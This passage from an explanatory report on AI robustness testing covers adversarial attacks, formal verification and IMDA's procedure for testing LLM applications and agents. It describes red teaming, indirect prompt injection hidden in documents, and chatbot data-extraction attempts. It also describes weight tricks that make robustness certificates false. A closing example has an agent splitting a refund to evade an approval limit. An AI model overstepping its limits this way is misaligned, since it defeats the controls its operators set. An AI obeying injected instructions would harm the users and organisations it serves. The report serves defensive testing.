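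Most of the loss in accuracy came from impossible records. A table usually stores a category as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. HopSkipJump, another attack made for images, put values as high as 247,739 into these columns. Silva and colleagues then ran versions of the attacks that repair each record at the end by rounding whole-number fields and keeping a single category. Accuracy under the repaired boundary attack was 90.1%.

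A2PM, a method that can follow the structure of a table, cut accuracy to 11.3% with valid records. It took a fifth of a second, compared with seven minutes for the boundary attack, which was designed for images. The boundary attack's raw result was misleading because it counted impossible records as errors. Its repaired result could make the model look robust because it missed most of the valid changes that cause errors. One likely reason is that the repair comes after the search has finished, so it can undo the change that caused the error.

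This is one model on one dataset, and "valid" is a weaker standard than "realistic". Silva and colleagues reduce the weight of altered records that lie too far from the originals, but their limit lets a record change both its protocol and its connection state without losing any weight. An intruder who changed both might no longer be able to carry out the intrusion. Silva and colleagues also check each field separately and leave rules that link fields to future work. In a credit table, such a rule would exclude a 19-year-old with 15 years of employment. *CaFA* (2025) proposes attacks on tabular models that keep altered records within database constraints of this sort and account for the effort each change takes.

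For the credit model, I expect a short custom test to be more useful than AI Verify's. The bank could list the fields that an applicant might misstate or a clerk might mistype, set a plausible range for each, and count how many decisions change when the values vary within those ranges. AI Verify's documented inputs don't include a way to set such ranges.

### Weak attacks make models look robust

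If the smallest change that fools an image classifier has size *r*, an attack can only find changes of size *r* or larger. A poor search therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

Researchers learned this from a defence called defensive distillation. An image classifier computes a raw score *z*ᵢ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

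where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The defence trains a network at a high temperature, trains a second network on the first one's outputs, and then uses the second network at *T* = 1. Dividing by 1 instead of a large *T* makes the numbers inside the formula much larger, so the probabilities end up almost exactly 0 or 1. A tiny change to a pixel then barely moves them. Gradient-based attacks need that movement to know which way to go, and their success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

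The defence left the networks about as easy to fool as before. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same attacks to the raw scores, the success rate returned to almost 100%. Brendel and colleagues got a similar result with the boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients. On handwritten digits, the typical squared change needed to fool the network was 0.0042 with the defence and 0.0036 without it. On small colour photos, the defence roughly doubled the change needed, but it was still tiny.

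An attack's strength can depend on the software library that implements it. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine image networks and scored each by how close it came to the best known result across all sizes of change, with 100% as a perfect match. An attack called APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the quantity that the attack tries to maximise. Two testers could therefore both run APGD on the same classifier and reach opposite conclusions about it. The comparison covers only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't show how good AI Verify's version of the boundary attack is.

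The standard response is to use stronger attacks. A tester can allow more steps, restart from different noise, and combine several attacks by keeping the smallest successful change for each image. Suppose one attack needs changes of size 2, 9 and 4 to succeed on three photos, and another needs 5, 3 and 4. If changes of up to 3.5 are too small to notice, each attack alone succeeds unnoticed on one photo, but the combined attack does so on two.

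More computing doesn't help if a defence blocks the type of attack being used, so researchers also design attacks for specific defences. Carlini and Wagner's switch to the raw scores was one of these adaptive attacks. To design one, the tester has to know how the defence works, which is difficult when a vendor provides only labels. The boundary attack is a sensible second check in that case, because it doesn't depend on gradients that a defence might hide.

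Standardised comparisons address the software problem. AttackBench, the framework that Cinà and colleagues used, runs every attack on the same models with the same limit on queries, and records the best change found within that limit, even if a later step made it worse. A company that has only AI Verify's result for an image model could do a simpler check by running a highly ranked attack on the same photos. If the second attack finds much smaller changes that fool the model, the first result overstated the model's robustness. If it doesn't, the company can be somewhat more confident in the model, though only a mathematical proof can rule out a better attack being found later.

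## Proving robustness mathematically

A formal proof covers every input in a chosen set, whereas an attack tries only some of them. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. They need the model's weights, so a company can't use them on a vendor's model that it can reach only through an API.

The property that verifiers most often check is local robustness. Let *x* be an input, such as a photo, and let *f* give the model's label. The model is robust at *x* for size *ε* if

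*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*,

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a photo, this allows every pixel to change at once, each by up to *ε*. Even a tiny colour photo of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each can stay the same or move one shade up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions of the photo, far too many to test one at a time.

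### A proof by hand

Take a very small network with two inputs and one output:

*y* = 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.2·ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network approves an application when *y* is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.2), *y* is 0.46, and the network is robust there if *y* stays positive whenever each input changes by up to *ε*.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn. With *ε* = 0.10, *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. So *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.1, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 0.9. The output is therefore at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.02, which proves the property.

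| *ε* | Interval bound on *y* | True minimum of *y* | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Proved |
| 0.11 | −0.024 | 0.02 | Robust, but the interval bound can't prove it |
| 0.12 | −0.068 | −0.02 | Not robust: (0.38, 0.32) is a counterexample |

The bound is too pessimistic at 0.11 because it combines the smallest possible *x*₁ − *x*₂ with the largest possible *x*₁ + *x*₂, and no single input produces both. The first needs *x*₁ = 0.39 and the second needs *x*₁ = 0.61.

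One remedy is to track the formula as well as the ranges. At *ε* = 0.11 both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and *y* is 1.8*x*₁ − 2.2*x*₂. Its minimum, at (0.39, 0.31), is 0.02, which proves the property.

In larger networks, the input to some ReLUs can be either positive or negative. If that input, *z*, ranges from *l* (below zero) to *u* (above zero), a verifier can enclose the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (*l*, 0) to (*u*, *u*), and the lower one is *αz*, where the verifier can choose any *α* between 0 and 1 to get the best bound. The lines allow every output the network can produce, plus some that it can't. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a property that holds for such an enclosure must also hold for the network.

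The other remedy is branch-and-bound, which splits the problem and bounds each part separately. At *ε* = 0.11, splitting the range of *x*₁ at 0.5 gives an interval bound of 0.196 for the upper half and −0.002 for the lower half. Splitting the lower half again at 0.445 gives bounds of 0.009 and 0.108 for its two parts. All three bounds are now positive, so with splitting, the crude interval method proves the property. At *ε* = 0.12 no amount of splitting would help, because the property is false.

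alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines both remedies. For large networks it mostly splits on neurons instead of inputs, treating "this ReLU's input is positive" and "this ReLU's input is negative" as separate cases. With 50 undecided neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, although good bounds eliminate most of them early. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. For this reason, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, verifiers for large networks usually give up completeness: they may fail to prove a property that is true. A verifier can therefore return "proved", a counterexample, or "unknown", and a report shouldn't count "unknown" as a failure of the model.

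### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The competition grew from 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that alpha-beta-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main cases. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on seven benchmarks.

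| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | Rules about which advice to give | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photos) | 138 million | Same label when between one and all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 0 |
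| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers (small photos) | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Networks trained to be provable (small photos) | Not given | Same label | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Whether a proof is feasible depends on the type of network as well as its size. The winner solved every VGG-16 case but only 62% of the cases for transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could prove robust and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so 62% isn't the share of ordinary photos that a verifier could handle.

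The traffic-sign results show that accuracy is a poor measure of robustness. Two of the three networks read more than 95% of German signs correctly, but the winning tool found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases and proved robustness in none.

Developers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this usually lowers its accuracy. One network in the "trained to be provable" benchmark labels 84% of small photos correctly, and for 66% the label is both correct and provably stable when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained and tested at 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) notes that provably robust networks don't yet match the accuracy of the best ordinary ones.

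A company without verification experts can still do some verification. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then tries to prove the property with straight-line bounds, without splitting. It solved 1,551 cases, but only 544 were proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total. The rest were counterexamples, so it is mainly a good tool for finding those.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 cases, only 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN builds on years of published research, so strong verifiers may soon take much less work to build.

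Verifiers can have bugs. The competition credited a tool called ACT with proving all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. But the organisers can reject a false proof only if some tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had removed most cases that had one. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten answers elsewhere that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so its perfect score on the transformer cases needs checking. Even alpha-beta-CROWN got one case wrong. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that separate software can check.

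### Larger models and language models

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works on much larger models, because it needs only their outputs. The tester adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. This vote is a new classifier, and it changes more slowly than the original. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning label has probability at least *p* (more than one half), then the vote can't change within a distance of

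*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. This is a simple form of the result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019.

Suppose *σ* is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and *p* is 0.9. Then *R* is about 0.32. *R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical photo, alters each number by only about a fifth of one shade.

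The guarantee is probabilistic because the tester estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, and there is a small chance that the estimate is too high. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a company that certifies the vote but deploys the original model, to avoid running it hundreds of times per photo, has no guarantee.

Proofs about language models still cover only narrow properties. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) when the numbers that represent the input text change slightly. The method proved this for 40% of 50 samples, with changes of up to 0.002.

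Even those certificates depend partly on testing. The method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, random sampling and attacks found no wrong certificates in 450 checks. That is good evidence, but not proof, that a factor of 2 is always large enough.

Another approach computes a single limit *L* on how fast the gap between the model's top score and any other score can change, and certifies an input if the gap is larger than *Lε*. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that this takes milliseconds and that researchers have recently applied it to models with billions of parameters. But it still only guarantees that small numerical changes to the input won't change the top answer, and rephrasing a question changes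 the numbers far more.

### What a proof is tied to

A proof holds for one network, one set of inputs, one property and one kind of arithmetic.

Retraining changes the network, and even a small change can make a proved property false. In the worked example, *y* stays positive at *ε* = 0.10. If retraining changes the 0.2 weight to 0.3, then *y* is −0.01 at (0.4, 0.3), which is inside the same set of inputs. A company therefore has to rerun the verifier each time it updates its model.

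The proof for the first applicant also doesn't carry over to a second applicant with different inputs, even with the original weights. The second applicant, at (0.5, 0.3), gets a positive score of 0.24, but *y* is −0.16 at (0.4, 0.4), which is within 0.10 of this applicant.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows that this limit is unavoidable. In one example, a classifier with a single input switches from one class to the other at about 0.6946. It is robust at 0.7 for changes smaller than 0.0054, but at the switching point it isn't robust for any *ε* above zero. Every classifier with continuous inputs and more than one possible answer has such points. The paper concludes that VNN-COMP results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". That conclusion is too strong if the result is about a particular photo, because the proof for that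 photo remains true. The objection is fair when someone proves robustness for 100 photos and then calls the whole model robust.

The share of test photos with a proof is therefore an ordinary test result, even though each proof is certain. A verifier that proves robustness for 66% of test photos could prove it for a much lower share of photos from a different camera or country. One of the traffic-sign networks read 96% of German signs correctly but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, and there is no guarantee that its robustness would fall any less.

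In one respect, though, proofs transfer better than test scores, because a proof doesn't depend on how common each input is. Suppose a bank proves that, for all incomes up to $500,000, its credit model never lowers an applicant's score when income rises and everything else stays the same. This remains true of the same model in another country, even if the customers there are completely different. But the proof stops being useful if most of them have incomes outside that range.

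### Proofs that fail in deployed code

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits.

Murray tested a certifier that came with a formal proof of correctness and found that some of its certificates were false for the deployed networks. For three normally trained image networks, the false certificates involved changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. A search found no false certificates at the sizes a tester would normally choose.

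The results were worse when Murray assumed that an attacker controls the weights. The attacker adds a huge constant inside the network and subtracts it later. In exact arithmetic the two cancel, so the certificates don't change. In floating point, the rounding errors grow with the constant and remain after the subtraction. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. For a network that classifies small colour photos, 7.9% of the certificates were false. These are minimum figures, since the search could have missed counterexamples.

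To fix this, Murray calculates a limit on the rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the scores. The new certifier rejects all the refuted certificates and loses few valid ones, except on the colour photos.

Computers may add the same numbers in a different order depending on the hardware, the software library or how many inputs they process at once, and rounding can then make the totals differ. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave well in one such environment and badly in another, and every verifier they tested missed some of the bad behaviour. They expect that a verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment to give a guarantee that holds there.

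This is probably a small risk at ordinary values of *ε* for a company that trained its own model, but it is a greater concern for a buyer who receives a model and a certificate from a stranger. In both cases, the report should include the number format, hardware and software library that the proof assumes.

### Collision avoidance and medical advice

ACAS Xu is a good subject for proof because people can write down what it should do. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. One rule is that if the other aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Engineers can turn these conditions into ranges for the five inputs, and the rule itself into a comparison between scores. Three verifiers settled all 186 cases, with a limit of about two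 minutes per case. In 47 cases the network broke the rule, and the verifier produced an input that engineers can examine.

Proving every rule still wouldn't show that the aircraft stay apart, because their separation also depends on how they move after each piece of advice. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for this harder problem, in which verifiers analyse the network together with the system it controls.

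"Gives safe medical advice" is much harder to specify. The input can be any text a patient might type, and whether an answer is safe depends on the patient's condition, changing medical knowledge, and what the patient does next. Nobody has fully formalized this property, so a verifier cannot prove it in full.

Part of the safeNLP benchmark uses sentences from a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots. An existing language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network sorts these into two classes. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, treat each version's 30 numbers as a point, and find the smallest box that contains all the points. They then try to prove that the small network gives the intended label everywhere in the box.

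A proof here covers only the small network. Another rewording of the same sentence might fall outside the box, and the label could be medically wrong. A counterexample can also mislead, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of a larger system. This is sensible, but a proof about the filter doesn't cover the chatbot's answers.

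Developers can still prove narrower properties. A hospital could specify that its system never displays a dose above a fixed limit for any drug on a list, and enforce this with ordinary code that checks every answer before the patient sees it. That would prevent one kind of harm, but not a missed emergency or a dangerous combination of drugs.

AI is making the proofs faster to write. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the theory and its machine-checked proofs, then personally checked the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems. For medical advice, someone would first have to write those statements, and writing proofs faster doesn't determine what they should be.

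## Testing applications and agents built on language models

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot's medical advice is safe, so a hospital has to test a sample of answers and decide whether they are good enough. IMDA's January 2026 Starter Kit sets out a voluntary procedure for this kind of testing. Companies identify the risks that matter for their application, test its outputs and then its components, and compare the results with pass marks they set beforehand. The kit covers the period after a company has built the application and its safeguards but before users get access.

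### Choosing which risks to test

The kit covers five risks. The failures in this table are invented examples, while the tests and components are IMDA's.

| Risk | Example of a failure | What the output tests measure | Components to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | A chatbot invents a fasting rule | Accuracy on its own subject; handling of questions outside it | Retrieval |
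| Bias in decision making | A hiring tool scores women lower | Differences between groups; effect of changing one attribute | Model, system prompt, input filters |
| Undesirable content | A chatbot explains how to commit a crime | Type of content; how easily users can elicit it; helpfulness | Filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | A chatbot reveals another customer's address | Type of data; how easily users can elicit it; helpfulness | Filters, system prompt |
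| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | A user talks a chatbot out of its rules | Resistance to direct and indirect attacks | Filters, system prompt |

Few applications need the same effort on all five. IMDA gives the example of a chatbot that summarises medical histories for hospital staff and suggests how urgently patients need care. The chatbot could invent a condition or leave one out, and it could recommend less care for some groups of patients, so IMDA puts inaccuracy and bias first. Because only staff use the chatbot, IMDA treats data leakage and hostile prompts as smaller concerns, but still recommends simple tests for minor risks.

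An internal application can still be attacked. In the 2025 pilot, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential intellectual property. The AI Verify Foundation says testers used red teaming on internal applications when a malicious insider could do significant harm. An attacker could also hide instructions in a referral letter that a hospital chatbot reads from outside the hospital.

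A company that wants a more formal ranking can estimate how severe each failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on who would be harmed and which other systems the application connects to. Failures become more likely when users can type anything they like, or when the application produces more text than anyone can review. Fine-tuning, or training the model further for a particular purpose, can also make failures more likely because it may weaken the developer's safeguards. The developer's safety results may then no longer hold for the fine-tuned model.

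CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, used a simpler method. It listed the platform's common uses, then checked which risks applied to them and whether those risks were serious. It worried mainly about wrong figures, but also considered that someone might prompt the system into reporting zero emissions. Other AI systems may read CREX's reports and use them to rank hotels, so a false figure could affect bookings before any person noticed it.

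### Testing the outputs

In output testing, testers treat the whole application as a black box. They send it messages like those users will send and score the replies. To test accuracy, they ask questions about the application's subject and some questions outside it, for which the right reply may be that the application can't help.

IMDA describes two tests for bias in decisions. The first, parity testing, compares outcomes across groups. In the pilot, the testing firm Fairly applied it to MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates. Fairly calculated impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, for sex, race and the two combined. The combined ratios can reveal a bias that the ratios for sex or race alone miss. For example, a tool might select candidates from two ethnic groups, A and B, as follows.

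| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Group B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The tool selects half of the men, half of the women and half of each ethnic group, so the ratios for sex and ethnicity are all 1. But when sex and ethnicity are combined, the ratio for women in group A and for men in group B is 40/60, or about 0.67.

The second, perturbation testing, changes only one attribute. A tester might submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. If the scores differ consistently, the name affects them. The test can miss indirect effects. A tool that marks down career breaks would give both copies the same score but could still select fewer women. Parity testing would detect the lower selection rate, but it wouldn't show whether the difference was justified.

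Parity testing also requires testers to know which group each person belongs to. The AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025), a summary of tests on an investment research assistant, lists collecting such sensitive attributes as one of the two main challenges.

When testing for undesirable content and data leakage, testers also check that the application is still useful, because a chatbot that refuses every request never leaks data or produces anything harmful. The tests of AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, included a false refusal rate, the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. A report should give the number of refusals alongside this rate, because the rate is 50% whether 2 of 4 refusals are wrong or 200 of 400, but far more travellers go without an answer in the second case.

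Testing resistance to attacks requires a more flexible method. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile prompt. In an indirect attack, the prompt is in a document or web page that the application reads. Automated red teaming uses a second language model as the attacker, which writes a prompt, scores the target's reply, revises the prompt and tries again until the target breaks its rules or the tester stops. The testing firm Prism Eval used such a tool to attack AskMax thousands of times in six categories, including misinformation and hate. An attacker allowed more attempts succeeds more often, so a success rate means little unless the report also states how many attempts the tool could make.

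Red teaming can use harmless prompts too. In late 2024, IMDA and the organisation Humane Intelligence asked experts from nine Asian countries to probe language models for cultural bias. The experts found bias in responses to everyday prompts as well as adversarial ones. Gender bias was the most common kind, often in situations involving women and caregiving.

### Testing the components

A user's message usually passes through several components. An input filter may block it or remove personal details. The developer's system prompt gives the model standing instructions, such as topics to avoid. A retrieval system searches a set of documents and adds relevant passages to the request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then writes a reply, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. AskMax has a similar design. According to the AI Verify Foundation's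 *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), its model works on validated queries, and a final module reviews each reply.

Testers can run a component alone, for instance by sending 500 messages through the input filter and counting how many it blocks. They can also compare the application's results with and without the component. This shows what the component adds, but it can mislead when safeguards overlap. If an input filter and an output filter each stop the same 90 out of 100 attacks, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless. Removing both lets those 90 attacks through. Testers therefore need to switch off combinations of safeguards as well as single ones.

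Component tests are worth running even when the outputs look good, because a correct answer can hide a retrieval fault. For example, a patient might ask the hospital's chatbot how long to fast before a scan. The search returns the wrong leaflet, but the model answers "six hours" from its general training. If six hours happens to be this hospital's rule, the answer passes an output test even though retrieval failed.

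The effect on a score can be large. In a test of 100 questions, the search might find the right leaflet for 80, and the chatbot might answer all of those correctly. It guesses on the other 20 and gets 15 right. The output test gives 95% accuracy, while a test of the search gives 80%. If the hospital later changes its rules and only 5 of the 20 guesses are still right, accuracy falls to 85% even though the model and the search haven't changed.

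To score the search itself, QuantPi's tests of the research assistant included the mean reciprocal rank,

MRR = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of questions and *r*ᵢ is the position of the first relevant document in the search results for question *i*. If the first relevant document comes first, second and fourth for three questions, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. The measure ignores everything after the first relevant document. It can therefore be high when a question needs two leaflets and the search finds only one.

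Testers also check whether the model sticks to the passages it receives, a property often called faithfulness. The AI Verify Foundation warns that this term covers two measurements. One counts answers that the passages support, and the other counts answers that the passages don't contradict. If a leaflet doesn't mention water and the chatbot tells the patient that water is fine, the answer fails the first measure and passes the second.

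Changi General Hospital in Singapore provides the pilot's clearest example of component testing. Its application reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends a follow-up schedule based on medical guidelines. The initial test compared the final output with a medical expert's version. The testing firm SoftServe then added two tests. The first compared the extracted facts with the expert's list. The second fed the extracted facts into the decision tree behind the guideline, which is a fixed set of rules that gives one recommendation for each set of facts. SoftServe then checked the application's recommendation against the decision tree's result.

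Together, the tests can locate a fault. In an invented guideline, patients with one or two growths return in five years, and those with three or more return in three. The table shows what could happen to a patient with four growths.

| Growths the application extracts | Its recommendation | Is the recommendation right? | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 years | Yes | None |
| 3 | 3 years | Yes | Extraction |
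| 2 | 5 years | No | Extraction |
| 4 | 5 years | No | Applying the guideline |
| 2 | 3 years | Yes | Both, and the errors cancel |

A test that checks only the recommendation would pass the application in three of these five cases, even though the application made at least one error in two of those three. If it again misses a growth in the next patient, who has three, its recommendation might be wrong.

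SoftServe ran the extra tests as ordinary Python scripts, so they depended less on an LLM judge, which can make errors. This approach takes more work, so the AI Verify Foundation considers it best for high-stakes uses. The approach also needs a guideline that leaves no room for judgement, which many applications don't have.

Outside testers often can't see inside the application. The firm Verify AI tested a public road-safety chatbot for an insurer, and according to the case summary from the AI Verify Foundation (2025), the causes of hallucinations are hard to find without seeing the retrieval process. Testers reported too little access to the application's internal steps in 4 of the 17 pilot cases. A company that wants component tests should therefore arrange access to the logs before it hires a tester.

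### The core benchmarks and what Moonshot automates

IMDA also lists "core benchmarks" for common situations, so that companies don't have to write every test themselves, and is gradually adding them to Project Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains that the tester selects the application, enters an API key and chooses a risk. Moonshot then sends the prompts and scores the replies, using either an answer key or an evaluator that Moonshot's developers chose for that benchmark.

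The next table compares IMDA's January 2026 list with the tests that the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* described in February 2026. AILuminate is a set of safety benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

| Risk | IMDA's core benchmarks | Tests in Moonshot's documentation (number of prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Singapore facts, Singapore law and ASEAN facts, all in development | MMLU (17,487); Facts About Singapore (276) |
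| Bias in decision making | None | None |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate for Western contexts; Singapore and ASEAN benchmarks in development | AILuminate (900 in 12 categories); Singapore Safety Questions (59); Real Toxicity Prompts (198,884) |
| Data leakage | None | AILuminate privacy test (100) |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | AILuminate Jailbreak, in development; PINT, on request; CyberSecEval 4; BIPIA | CyberSecEval 3 prompt injections (251) |

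IMDA left two of the gaps on purpose. It offers no benchmark for bias in decisions because each use has its own definition of fairness and legitimate reasons for a decision. A bank can reasonably consider income when deciding whether to grant a loan, but a hospital shouldn't when deciding who needs urgent care. IMDA also offers no benchmark for data leakage because each application has access to different sensitive data. Moonshot's privacy test doesn't fill this gap because its generic prompts can't show whether a particular hospital's chatbot will disclose a patient's records.

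The other gaps reflect unfinished work. IMDA was developing five of the benchmarks and planned to add them to Moonshot from 2026, but the February documentation lists none of them, though it does list two older, smaller sets of questions about Singapore. For harmful content in a Singapore context, IMDA suggests using the public datasets RabakBench and SGHateCheck until its own benchmark is ready. The kit also marks CyberSecEval 4 as available in Moonshot, but the documentation still lists version 3, with an upgrade planned. Testers should check Moonshot's current list before planning around the kit.

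Some of the available tests are also a poor fit for chatbots. IMDA warns that multiple-choice questions alone won't give meaningful results for a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations. Yet Moonshot's accuracy tests for the Starter Kit are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about Singapore. These mostly measure what the model already knows rather than how well it uses a company's own documents.

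A test's name can also suggest that it covers more than it does. AILuminate's test of specialised medical advice has 25 prompts and, according to Moonshot's documentation, checks for advice given without a disclaimer. By that definition, a chatbot could pass even if it recommended a dangerous dose, as long as it also told the patient to consult a doctor.

### What testers did in the pilot and the Sandbox

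In the 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, testers rarely relied on ready-made benchmarks. Each of the 17 applications had to be in use or being prepared for use, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model. Nine applications were in full use, seven had a limited release and one was still in testing. Twelve served an organisation's own staff.

The 16 testing firms often combined several methods. They used simulation in 10 cases, data specific to the application in 9, red teaming in 7 and benchmarks in 5. They chose benchmarks for risks that many applications share, such as toxic content. Most tests had a few hundred test cases, but Prism Eval and Verify AI ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

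Simulation means generating unusual but plausible situations. To test AskMax, the testing firm Guardrails AI worked with the airport to describe different types of traveller, then used a language model to write large numbers of prompts for them. Another testing firm, Resaro, introduced missing values, wrong numbers and logical errors into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant.

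Testers reported trouble finding or generating suitable test data in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people had to annotate them again before software could use them for scoring. Verify AI used a language model to write questions from the same document that the road-safety chatbot uses. This is quick, but the questions probably stay closer to the document's wording and contents than real drivers' questions would.

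The pilot's main limit is that IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the test results. The pilot is good evidence of how specialists test applications and what makes testing difficult, but its main report can't show how often the applications failed or whether simulation found more faults than red teaming. The companies also chose which risks to test and, because time was short, left out some they considered important.

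The pilot led to a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) counts 30 tested applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. Judging by the foundation's *Case Study Compendium*, that total includes the 17 from the pilot, so 13 were new. Under the rules in the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay confidential between the company and its tester unless they agree to share them. Participants must still publish their methods and difficulties, and they shouldn't expect a certificate from regulators.

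Some of the published lessons are still useful. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes tests of LawNet AI, which answers legal research questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. Resaro found that general-purpose methods for generating test questions don't suit specialised fields, partly because a newer judgment can supersede an older one. It also found that a small change in the framing of a legal question can change the correct answer, so a tester who rewords a question to test robustness has to check that the original answer is still right.

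Other cases support IMDA's focus on applications. In the pilot, Resaro found that the same language model could pass or fail hallucination tests in different systems, depending on the subject and how the prompt was structured. After tests of a customer service chatbot that had to handle religious, royal and political sensitivities, the AI Verify Foundation reported that companies can't "copy-paste" safeguards from one context to another.

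### What changes with agents

An agent's tools are programs or services such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment system, and its permissions determine which tools and data it may use. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps from the user's request to the final result.

In its summary of IMDA's governance framework for agents, the law firm Rajah & Tann distinguishes erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope. In the framework, IMDA asks companies to test whether agents carry out tasks accurately, follow policies and use tools properly. IMDA also says that the risk from an action depends on its scope, whether it can be reversed, and how independently the agent works.

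Some faults appear only in the whole trajectory. For example, a shop might let an agent refund up to $100 per customer without approval. If a customer asks for $150 and the agent makes two payments of $75, a test of the outcome would find nothing wrong, because the customer gets the right amount. Checking each payment separately would also miss the fault, since each is below $100. A tester has to add up the payments in the log to see that the agent broke the rule.

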